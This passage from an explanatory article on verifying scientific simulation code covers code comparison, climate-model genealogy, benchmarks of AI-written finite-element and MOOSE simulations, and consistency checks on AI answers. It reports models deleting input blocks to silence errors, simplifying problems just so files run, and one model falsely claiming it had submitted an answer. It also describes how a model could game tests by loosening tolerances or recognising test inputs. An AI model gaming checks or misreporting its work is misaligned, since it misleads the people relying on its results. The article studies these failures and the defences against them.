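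Extra codes do help a user who takes the most common answer instead of requiring all the codes to agree. Three codes then fail to give the right answer 3.9% of the time and five fail 2.02% of the time, but adding more codes cannot bring the failure rate below 2%.

Reducing the common cause works much better. If it accounts for one percentage point of the ten instead of two, the chance of error after two codes agree falls to 1.2%. For the rod, looking up the conductivity in a second table would be more useful than writing a third program that uses the first table.

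The percentages here are invented. In practice, nobody knows the size of the shared part, and it is rarely common to all the codes. In the radar experiment, different groups of versions shared different faults, so adding a version could still expose a mistake that the earlier ones shared.

### Codes that came to agree

Materials physicists have carried out one of the most thorough comparisons, using codes for density-functional theory, which calculates the properties of a solid from the behaviour of its electrons. The theory needs an approximate formula, called a functional, for part of the energy. Many groups have written their own codes, and for a long time a reader could not easily tell whether two published results differed because of the physics or the software.

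Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, had all the codes use the same functional, known as PBE, so that only the numerical methods and their implementation could differ. They compared 15 codes in 40 variants on crystals of 71 elements. For each crystal, a code calculated how the energy changes as the crystal expands or contracts. To compare two codes, they shifted the two energy curves so that their lowest points had the same energy, then took the root-mean-square gap between them over a range of volumes:

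Δ = √[ (1/(V₂ − V₁)) ∫ (E_a(V) − E_b(V))² dV ]

Here E_a and E_b are the two curves, and the integral runs from volume V₁ to V₂. Comparing whole curves is stricter than comparing a single number, because two codes could agree on the lowest-energy volume and still disagree on how hard the crystal is to compress.

The recent methods agreed about as closely as high-precision experiments do, and older ones agreed less closely. Many of the codes save work by using a pseudopotential, which replaces the nucleus and inner electrons of an atom with a simpler, smoother force. Several groups often use the same ready-made table of pseudopotentials, so an error in it could affect all their codes, as the wrong table did in the rod example. Codes that calculate all the electrons do not need these tables, which makes them a useful check on those that do.

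*How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (Bosoni, Beal and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison from pure elements to compounds. It covered 96 elements in ten crystal structures each, six of them oxides, for a total of 960 curves. Two all-electron codes had to agree on these curves before the results became a reference for testing and improving nine pseudopotential-based approaches.

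The disagreement between codes has probably shrunk partly because developers adjusted their pseudopotentials to match the reference. This is a sensible way to improve them, but later agreement with the same reference is then no longer independent evidence. Agreement between codes also doesn't test whether the functional is accurate. With the PBE functional, the codes give very similar values for the spacing of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal, about 5.47 ångströms, which is nearly 1% larger than the experimental value of 5.43.

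### The dispute over code comparison

Some specialists in verification think people rely on comparison far too much. In *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf call its use for validation "improper and dangerous". They accept that it may contribute to code verification, but say that better tests should come first. Roy similarly says that an unverified code cannot be used to verify another.

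Silicon illustrates the objection to treating agreement between codes as validation, since no amount of agreement would have revealed the 1% error. Calibration makes this problem worse. Oberkampf and Trucano (2007), in *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, observe that when a simulation of a complicated process does not match the measurements, analysts often adjust its parameters until it does. If two groups have adjusted their codes to the same measurements, the codes will tend to agree on similar cases even if the physics in both is wrong.

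The objection to verifying a new code by comparing it with a well-known one is that people tend to treat the well-known one as correct. Oberkampf and Trucano describe a study by Abanto and colleagues that ran three commercial flow codes on fairly simple verification problems, with poor results. Oberkampf and Trucano accept a computed solution as a benchmark if somebody has established how accurate it is, and they list highly accurate numerical solutions alongside manufactured and classical ones.

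Hatton draws the opposite lesson from the seismic packages. He wants scientists to check every computed result with at least one independent program, and suggests using parallel computers for this instead of for speed. He believes comparison has exposed long-lived faults that every other technique had missed. He knows of Knight and Leveson's result and accepts that programs can agree and still be wrong, but considers comparison a big step forward from scientists passing the same code around.

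The seismic study shows that comparing independent codes finds faults that ordinary industrial testing misses. All the companies had quality systems and written testing policies, some exceptionally thorough, yet their testing had missed the faults. The claim about other techniques holds only for those the companies had used, because nobody checked whether well-designed tests of a single code would also have missed the faults. For example, a tester could look for a shift of one time sample in a single package by feeding in one sharp spike and seeing where it comes out.

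It seems right to start with a manufactured solution where one is practical, because it shows which code is wrong and its exact answer does not depend on another program. Comparing codes can then check what the manufactured problem left out, such as the handling of real input files.

For some models, no other test is a good substitute for comparing codes. A climate model, for example, contains many rules that switch on and off, such as the one for when a cloud starts to rain. Manufactured solutions can test the parts, but no exact solution exists for the long-term behaviour of the whole. In 1994 Isaac Held and Max Suarez proposed a compromise for the part of an atmosphere model that calculates the winds. They replaced the complicated physics with two simple rules, one pulling the temperature towards a fixed pattern and one slowing the wind near the ground. Any group can build these rules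 into its own code and compare its long-run averages with those of others. All the groups then work from the same specification, as they did for the main sequence in the seismic study.

Complete climate models do not share a specification in this sense. Each modelling group chooses its own equations for clouds, so two models without coding faults may still disagree because their equations reflect different but defensible views of how clouds work.

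### Climate models with common ancestors

Agreement between climate models is also hard to interpret, because many of them derive from the same code. Groups often start from another centre's atmosphere or ocean code and change parts of it. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, used published descriptions to trace the history of 167 models and sorted them into 12 main families. A fault or doubtful approximation in the original code can remain in every later model whose developers did not change that part.

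A tester who treats such models as independent will give their agreement too much weight. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, analyzed the errors of 24 models in simulating twentieth-century climate. They estimated that together the models contained as much information as 7.5 to 9 unrelated models, depending on the method.

Shared code only partly explained the similar errors. Models from different centres also had similar errors, as one might expect when their developers read the same papers, use similar grids and adjust their models to the same observations. A family tree of the code would not show these connections. Similarly, the students at Virginia and Irvine worked separately but still overlooked the same 180° angle.

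## Checking simulation code written by AI

Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, can write a simulation program from a description in ordinary English, and they can also write its tests. In the radar experiment, programmers who worked separately still made some of the same mistakes. The risk of shared mistakes is greater when one model writes both the program and its tests.

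### Writing the program and writing the tests

*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) measures the two skills separately. Its 33 tasks come from a first graduate course on the finite element method, which divides an object into small pieces, works out how each piece resists deformation, and combines the pieces into one large set of equations. In each task, a model reads the description of a function and has to write it in one attempt, without running it. The benchmark then runs the function on several inputs and compares the results with those of a reference program. The model fails the task if any result doesn't match.

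The model also writes tests for the same function. A test counts only if the reference program passes it and a set of deliberately faulty programs all fail it. For example, one faulty program calculates the stiffness of a beam but swaps the two numbers for its resistance to bending in each direction. The resulting table of stiffnesses is still symmetric, as it should be, so a symmetry check misses the mistake. Comparing the beam's deflection with the textbook formula catches it. The test beam's two resistances are 0.04 and 0.06, so the swap makes the deflection a third too small in one direction and half too large in the other. If the beam were square, the two numbers would be equal and this test would also miss the mistake.

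Ten models took part. These were the results for the three that Mohammadzadeh and colleagues ran five times:

| Model | Tasks solved in a single run | Solved at least once in five runs | Solved in all five runs | Tests that counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29 | 30 | 26 | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28 | 29 | 16 | 71.9% |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 28 | 19 | 73.8% |

The weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, solved 6 tasks. All ten models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The gap between the third and fourth columns should matter to users of any model, because a model that has written a function correctly once may get it wrong the next time.

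None of the models solved the three tasks that required them to work out geometric stiffness, which describes how the load a beam already carries changes its resistance to bending. Engineers need it to predict when a frame will buckle. When the benchmark supplied functions for all the parts, nine of the ten models combined them into a correct buckling program. But none of the models' tests for that program earned credit, and the score does not show whether the tests rejected the correct program or accepted a faulty one.

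The prompt gave each test's name and purpose, so choosing what to check was not even part of the task. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues suggest that models' training data may have contained few physics-based tests. They also note that systems able to run and correct their code may do better than models limited to a single attempt.

### Simulations that run but solve the wrong equation

A benchmark can compare a program with a reference, but users who ask for a new simulation have no reference, and many will be satisfied if it runs. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading a successful run can be, using MOOSE, an open-source finite-element platform. A MOOSE user writes an input file made of blocks that each add a term to the equation or set a condition. For the heated rod, the file would contain one block for −k u″, one for the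 heat supply, and one for the temperature at each end.

Each type of block always stands for the same kind of term, so it is possible to work backwards from the file to the equation. Song and colleagues wrote a program that looks up every block in a table. It lists the terms, boundary conditions, starting values and coefficients, and whether the problem changes over time. It then compares this list with the intended one, without any help from a language model. The score is

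1 − (total weight of the mismatches) / (total weight of all items checked)

A missing time derivative has the largest weight, 4, because without it the code computes a steady temperature instead of one that changes over time. The wrong type of boundary condition has a weight of 2, and a missing source term has a weight of 0.7.

They tried this on 220 problems in heat flow, elasticity, fluid flow and other areas of physics, with an expert's input file as the reference for each. In one version of the experiment, the models could repair their files using MOOSE's error messages, and in another they got a report of mismatches in the equation instead. In both, the same automatic tool filled in routine details that MOOSE needs. Percentages in the table are of all 220 problems, and a file counts as right if it scored at least 0.85.

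| Model | Feedback | Ran and right | Ran but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Error messages | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equation mismatches | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Error messages | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equation mismatches | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Error messages | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equation mismatches | 60.0% | 27.7% |

When the feedback was error messages, about half of the files that ran were wrong. "Ran" is used loosely here and includes files that started solving before the first error or showed no error within two seconds.

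In one problem, a substance was supposed to decay into a second one. The AI model left out the term that linked them, so the two substances changed independently. It added the term after one report of the mismatches. In another example, the code was supposed to apply convective cooling at a boundary but held the boundary at a fixed temperature instead, so the result near it was off by about 80 degrees.

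Refining the grid would not expose mistakes like these, because the results would converge to the exact solution of the wrong equation. Manufactured solutions normally test the solver, which may be working correctly here. To confirm that running an input file reveals little about whether it is correct, Song and colleagues deliberately changed 30 files and ran both versions of each, and every run converged.

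Their score also misses some errors. It accepts any coefficient within 10% of the intended value, so a rod with its conductivity mistyped as 1.01 would get full marks. A file with a serious mistake can also score highly because of the weights. Suppose the rod had only four items to check: the −k u″ term, with a weight of 3; the heat supply, with a weight of 0.7; and the type of boundary condition at each end, with a weight of 2 each. A file that omitted the heat supply would score 1 − 0.7/7.7, or 0.91, although every temperature would be zero.

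Of the imperfect files that models wrote without feedback, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or material properties. These files had an average score of 0.94, so Song and colleagues added a second check that compares those values directly. This check could be applied to 176 files. In 32 of them, it found wrong values even though the equation itself looked right or nearly right.

The method depends on MOOSE's fixed blocks. It also worked in small trials with four other simulation languages, but in an ordinary program like the rod code, the equation can be implicit in loops and array indices, where a lookup table doesn't help.

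### One misreading can pass every test

In the benchmark, an expert's file defined what each user wanted. In normal use no such file exists, so Song and colleagues have a language model read the request and write the list of intended terms. If the model misreads the request and then writes an input file that matches its misreading, the comparison does not detect the error.

Manufactured solutions have the same weakness when a single model does all the work. Suppose a user asks for a rod whose conductivity rises steadily from 1 at the left end to 2 at the right, so k = 1 + x. The heat flow is −k u′, so the correct equation is

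−(k u′)′ = f

A model might instead put the new k into the equation for constant conductivity and solve −k u″ = f. The correct equation also contains the term −k′u′.

The model tests its own program with the manufactured solution sin πx. It substitutes this into its own equation and gets f = (1 + x)π² sin πx. The program solves that equation correctly, so its error falls by a factor of about 4 each time the spacing halves. This is the second-order convergence that the model's pass rule requires, so the program passes.

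The correct equation gives a different source term:

f = (1 + x)π² sin πx − π cos πx

With this one, the test now fails because the program's temperature at x = 0.25 approaches 0.643 instead of 0.707 as the grid gets finer.

The heat balance for the whole rod does not reveal the mistake. With uniform heating of 8, the outflows calculated from the program's temperatures and the correct conductivity approach 3.09 on the left and 4.91 on the right as the grid is refined, which add up to exactly the heat supplied. The effect of the missing term cancels over the full length because the conductivity rises at a constant rate and both ends have the same temperature. It does not cancel over the left half, which receives 4 units of heat but loses only 3.32.

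The simplest remedy is for the user to state the equation. Separate algebra software can then derive the source term from it, as Mathematica did in the tests of Premo and Wind. The software won't detect a wrong equation, so if the model enters −k u″ = f, the software will do the algebra correctly and return the wrong source term. The user should also decide what counts as passing before seeing any results. Users who can't write down the equation can instead check the results against a physical fact they know independently, such as the heat balance over part of the rod.

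A second model could read the request separately, and the user could review any differences between the two readings. In a related experiment, Song and colleagues had one model read the request and another write the file. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.765 when it worked from its own reading and 0.772 when it worked from GPT-5.4's, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.792 when it did both. They did not use one reading to check the other, so the experiment did not measure how often two models misread a request in the same way.

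Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote test oracles or acted as oracles themselves. They asked what a person would cite to defend each verdict, such as a written specification, another program, or just the model's own knowledge. In just over half of the studies, the verdict did not rest on a specification. Such oracles work without a written specification, but a user who doubts a verdict has less to check it against.

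Some of the systems Mughal and Bilal reviewed have a model write several programs and treat the answer the programs agree on as correct. Mughal and Bilal consider this weaker than comparison with an independently developed program, because the same model wrote all the programs. They base this ranking on principle rather than measured error rates. They also found that researchers most often judged an oracle by how closely it resembled a known one, and less often by whether it caught planted faults, which is the method FEM-Bench uses.

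### When passing becomes the goal

A model that has to make a program pass a check can alter the check instead of fixing the program. Song and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked models to review and fix their input files. If a block referred to a material property that the file did not define, the models often deleted the block. This removed the error message, but sometimes also removed part of the physics. In one elasticity problem, the model deleted the terms for the forces inside the material, and the score fell from 0.61 to 0.

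Song and colleagues also measured the effect of rewarding execution directly. On 20 problems with several interacting processes, DeepSeek V4 Flash at first produced only 4 files that ran. They then told it that whenever the full problem was difficult, it should write a minimal version that would run, and 16 files ran. In four cases, the new file ran but scored at least 0.1 lower than the original. One request was for a simulation of heat and carbon spreading through a two-dimensional steel part, but the new file simulated only the temperature, along a line. Since the instructions invited simplification, these results do not show how often a model would simplify a problem unprompted.

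A model that can edit a numerical test could loosen the tolerance or drop the finer grids until the rod code with the mistyped conductivity passes. It could also get the off-by-one code to pass by checking it only at the midpoint. A program could recognise the input π² sin πx, an obvious choice for a test, and return sin πx without solving the equation.

Testers can prevent most of this by keeping the tests where the model cannot edit them. They can also choose the manufactured solution after the model has finished the program, for the same reason that the random vectors in Freivalds' matrix check must stay secret. For the rod with k = 1, a tester could draw two random numbers a and b and use

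u = a sin πx + b sin 2πx, with f = π² (a sin πx + 4b sin 2πx)

A program that recognises one particular heat supply will not recognise this one.

The same concern applies when a test result becomes a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For code, the score is often simply whether the program passes. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, argue that this discards too much information about a numerical solver, since two programs can both run and have errors that differ by orders of magnitude. Their reward is

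R = V · exp(−L₁/T₁) · exp(−L₂/T₂)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. L₁ is the overall difference between the program's output and a hidden reference solution, relative to the size of the reference. L₂ measures how far the program's residual is from the reference's. The constants T₁ and T₂ set how quickly the reward falls. Each exponential equals the chance of passing a test whose tolerance is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean T.

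With the mistyped conductivity, L₁ is 0.0099. This would reduce the reward by only 9% if T₁ were 0.1, but by 63% if T₁ were 0.01. The choice of T₁ therefore determines how strongly training discourages small faults.

The factors multiply, so a good residual cannot make up for wrong temperatures. Cai and colleagues compare the program's residual with the reference's because the reference is itself an approximation. A program can therefore lose reward for being more accurate than the reference. A fault in the reference would be worse, because training would teach the model to reproduce it.

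Before the reinforcement learning, the models learned from working solvers that covered 71 standard numerical methods and eight families of equations. Cai and colleagues checked these solvers with self-convergence, which compares a solver's results on successively finer grids. They also used manufactured solutions, which can catch faults that self-convergence misses, such as the mistyped conductivity.

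The full reward outperformed a reward only for running by 8 to 13 percentage points and reduced the root-mean-square error by 38%. Cai and colleagues report that their small trained models matched or beat much larger ones that wrote solvers in a single attempt. Their models also improved on some kinds of equation absent from training.

### Agents with a flawed simulator

AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, also run simulators that other people wrote. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether agents notice when such a simulator is unreliable. The agent has to find a plate's conductivity, its heat capacity, and how fast its back loses heat to the air. It starts with data from one heating experiment, can design four more, and can fit a heat-conduction simulator to the measurements. For each property, it then gives a range that it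 is 95% sure contains the true value.

In some tasks the simulator's default grid or time step is too coarse, and in others the simulator leaves out an effect that occurs in the "real" plate, such as heat loss through the sides. The "real" plate is itself a more detailed simulation, so the exact answers are known.

A grader like this needs a trustworthy simulator, and Weston and colleagues tested theirs with nearly all the main kinds of check. They compared it with exact solutions, which it matched to within 0.01% to 1%. They checked that heat supplied equals heat stored plus heat lost, to one part in a billion. They also measured the order of accuracy in time and space, and confirmed that the two-dimensional version gives the same temperatures as the one-dimensional one when the sides are insulated. These tests run automatically after every change to the code.

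They also checked that each trap produces wrong results. The coarse grid makes the early rise in surface temperature wrong by more than 10%. Stopping the solver too early makes the temperatures wrong by more than half a degree, but energy is still conserved, so checking the heat balance would not reveal the error.

The nine models ran at their default settings and tried each task three times. The table gives the share of stated ranges that contained the true value:

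| Model | Solver too coarse | Simulator missing physics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37% | 22% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 77% | 20% |

The five newest proprietary models never missed the problem with the coarse solver. An agent can find it by rerunning the same case on a finer grid, which is standard procedure, but no similar routine check reveals missing physics.

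Checking the fit and the prediction did not reveal the problem either. When physics was missing, the current Claude models and Astra still predicted a further measurement within their stated range every time, because the fit had adjusted the properties to compensate. A researcher could similarly hide the wrong conductivity in the rod code by raising the heat supply.

Astra did well largely because it chose experiments in which the missing physics had little effect. For example, if conductivity changes with temperature, gentle heating keeps the change small. Even when Astra did not name the cause, its ranges contained the true value in 82% of cases. Telling the three weaker Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges did not help, but letting them reason for longer did. At its second-highest effort setting, Opus reached 97%, although it wrote more than ten times as much text.

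At the highest setting, Opus used up its text allowance in 33 of 198 runs without submitting an answer. In 16 of those runs, its output included a false claim that it had submitted one. Testers should therefore run the checks directly and keep the output, rather than treat a model's statement that its code passed as evidence.

Weston and colleagues also cite a study by Orestis Oikonomou and Bogdan Raonic that describes something close to tampering with a numerical test. Agents in the study chose which data a checking program received, and an overly coarse summary could make a physical effect seem absent.

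### Neural networks in place of the numerical scheme

A learned solver is a neural network that produces the temperatures itself, rather than writing or using an ordinary solver. Cai and colleagues describe two common kinds. A physics-informed network takes a position and returns the temperature there, and training adjusts it to reduce the residual. A neural operator takes the whole heat supply and returns the whole temperature curve, and it is typically trained on solutions from an ordinary solver. If those solutions came from the rod code with the mistyped conductivity, the operator would learn temperatures that are 1% too low.

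Suppose a physics-informed network for the sine problem has learned

u = sin πx + 0.002 sin 5πx

The temperatures are off by at most 0.2%. Cai and colleagues mention PDEBench, a benchmark that measures the average error against a reference solution. This network would score very well on that measure, but its heat balance is off by 1%, since the slopes at the two ends give an outflow of 6.35 and the total heat supply is 6.28. The residual reaches 0.49, or 5% of the peak heat supply, because differentiating the small ripple twice multiplies it by 25π².

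Refining the grid does not help to check this network. The network gives 1.002 at the midpoint whether the user prints 4 intervals or 400, so the differences between grids are zero and the grid convergence index indicates no error. Increasing the network size, the number of training points or the length of training could reduce the error. In general, however, none of these quantities has a formal order of accuracy, such as the central difference's order of 2, because training may settle on a poor solution however large the network is. A tester can still measure how the error changes as they increase, but has no theoretical rate to compare it with.

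Some neural networks conserve heat by design. If a network predicts the heat flow between neighbouring cells, the heat that leaves one cell enters the next, even before training. A conservation check therefore gives no information about the network's accuracy, just as it gave none for the oscillator that rescaled its own energy.

Testing relations between runs is more useful here than it was for the rod code, where the grid equations guarantee that doubling the heat supply doubles the temperatures. An ordinary neural operator has no such guarantee. If it was trained only on heat supplies up to a certain size, doubling a large one takes the input outside the training data, and a wrong answer there may well fail the test.

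The residual is the best check for a single answer because it works however the answer was found. The 2025 search for fluid singularities relied on it. For the rod, the temperature error is at most an eighth of the largest residual, so the network's temperatures in the example must be within 0.062 of the true values. This bound is about 30 times the actual error and may be too loose for some users, who can give the network's temperatures to an ordinary iterative solver as a first guess. The solver removes the ripple, and the usual convergence tests apply to the result.

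## AI answers that evaluators could not have computed

All the earlier checks work on a program that an AI model has written, because the tester can run the program on any problem. But people often ask AI models for an answer instead of a program. A drug company might ask whether a new compound will harm the liver, or a government might ask how likely a drought is within ten years. Suppose a model gives the rod's midpoint temperature as 0.990, without any code. The tester cannot calculate a residual or a heat balance from that single number.

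A language model is a program, so the tester can still run it on other questions whose answers can be checked. However, the rod code solves the same grid equations for every heat supply, while a language model may reproduce one answer from its training text, calculate the next and guess a third. Its success on test questions is therefore weaker evidence that it correctly answered the question the tester cannot check.

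### Problems built from a known answer

A manufactured solution is useful because building a problem from its answer can be much easier than solving it. Many problems outside simulation have this property. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A tester who multiplied the primes can therefore grade a model on factoring the product, a task that no human expert could do.

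With factoring, the tester could also check the answer by multiplying the model's factors together. A planted answer is more useful when the model's own answer is hard to check. If a tester hides five faults in a long program and a model reports four of them, the tester knows the model missed one, even though the report doesn't show it. Weston and colleagues planted answers this way by using a detailed simulation as the "real" plate, and their benchmark clearly separated the models.

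Planted problems can be easier than real ones. Suppose a tester multiplies 1,009 by 1,013 and asks a model to factor the product, 1,022,117. The next square above the product is 1,011², which is larger by 2², so the factors are 1,011 − 2 and 1,011 + 2. This method is quick only when the two primes are close together. A model that used only this method would pass every test if the tester always picked neighbouring primes, but it would fail on most other large numbers.

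The tester also needs a way to work backwards from an answer to a problem. Nobody can start from "safe for the liver" and construct a new compound with that property, so the tester has to use compounds that laboratories have already studied, and their results may be in the model's training text.

### Contradictions between answers

Checking an AI model's answers for consistency is a closer counterpart to using conservation laws and relations between runs. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for contradictions among a model's answers when nobody can judge them one by one. They describe this as a form of metamorphic testing. Under each rule, if the inputs satisfy a relation P, the correct answers must satisfy a relation Q, and a person must be able to verify both. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving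 the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

Chess was their example of a task at which programs already far exceed people. The engine Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game if there are no pawns and no castling. Swapping the two players' positions or playing the only legal move also makes no difference. Playing the engine's recommended move should also leave its rating nearly unchanged. The table shows how often Leela's ratings before and after each change differed by more than a given amount.

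| Change to the position | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after the move Leela recommended was played.

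Language models did much worse at forecasting. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should sum to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. It violated a harder rule, which links conditional probabilities, by that much in 58.8% of cases. In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant suspects bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail but would have granted it to the same person with a worse criminal record.

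A later study measured contradictions in money. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, and will buy tickets at those prices. A trader can sell it a ticket on each for $1.10 in total and will have to pay out exactly $1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, score each contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee, under a trading rule that is stricter near 0% and 100%. For an event with forecast a and its opposite with forecast b, the score is

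V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

This is zero when a and b add up to 1. It is 0.010 when they are 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.057 when they are 0.89 and 0.01, though both sums are 0.1 away from 1.

Paleka and his co-authors applied ten consistency rules to forecasters built on eight language models, then compared the contradictions with the forecasters' errors once the outcomes were known. For the rule that the chance of P, times the chance of Q given P, must equal the chance of both, the correlation between contradictions and errors was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so on the second set the more contradictory forecasters tended to be slightly more accurate. They attribute part of the overall correlation to better models being both more consistent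 and more accurate.

Consistent forecasts can also be useless. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question always gives an event and its opposite probabilities that sum to 100%. Similarly, the rod code with the mistyped conductivity passed every relation between runs.

More recent models still give contradictory answers. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave 1,587 questions to a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news, and tried several ways to fix the contradictions in its forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

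| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "must add up to 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest adjustment that makes all forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model without special training reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| A trained model reconciles them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The two repairs that removed every contradiction did less for accuracy than the two that left some. Suppose the forecasts for an event and its opposite are 0.9 and 0.3. The smallest repair changes them to 0.8 and 0.2. If the true chance of the event is 0.7, this improves the first forecast but spoils the second, which was right. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but correcting it takes information about the events. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning from their trained model, the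 improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

### Agreement between models

An evaluator who cannot solve a problem can give it to several AI models and see whether they agree. The earlier calculation of how strongly agreement supports an answer used invented percentages for shared errors, but researchers have measured how often AI models' errors coincide.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, using answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in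 common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Shared errors are also a problem when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models grade 39 models without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers (51% right against 41%).

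All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers were more similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that continues, model judges will become less independent as people rely on them more.

Kohli translated such correlations into a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth

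n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, n is 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could never be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for judges that are equally accurate and whose errors all have the same positive correlation.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, while nine independent judges would have been right on 99.99% when unanimous. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than majority answers overall, which were right on only 72% of all items. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so panels may do better on questions with clearer answers.

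The problem also arises with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user without an answer key could not tell which one.

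*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so by the same formula 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

Agreement has been a better guide to correctness in other panels. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) put 169 radiology questions to 34 models and found a correlation of nearly 0.9 between how many models agreed and how reliably they were right. Part of this correlation probably comes from how the two are measured, because when the majority is right, the share of models that agree is also the share that are right. Most models still agreed on a wrong answer to a few questions. Agreement seems to be reasonable evidence on questions that models usually get right, but much weaker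 evidence on hard ones, where an evaluator most needs it.

### Letting the model compute for longer

A tester can refine a simulation's grid to see whether the output settles, and can increase an AI model's computation for the same purpose. Leela comes closest to the numerical case. When Fluri and colleagues let it search eight times as many positions before each rating, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Plotted against the amount of search on logarithmic axes, the counts lay almost on a straight line, as discretisation errors do when a grid is refined. If the number of contradictions is proportional to 1/Nᵖ, where N is the amount of search, p is between about 0.5 and 0.9. This exponent is a kind of observed order, but there is no formal order to compare it with.

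Many language models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested whether an answer that has stopped changing is likely to be right. They saved each chain and asked the model for its current answer after every 64 tokens (words or parts of words). They considered an answer settled when three answers in a row agreed and none contained a hesitation such as "wait".

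One model attempted mathematics problems 1,500 times, and its answer settled at some point in 1,477 of those attempts. The first settled answer was right 50.5% of the time, while the final answer was right 90.7% of the time. On one problem, the model gave 37 in ten consecutive readings before reaching the correct answer, 46. In a wider test with two models and three sets of problems, the first settled answer was right 27.5% of the time and the final answer 85.2%.

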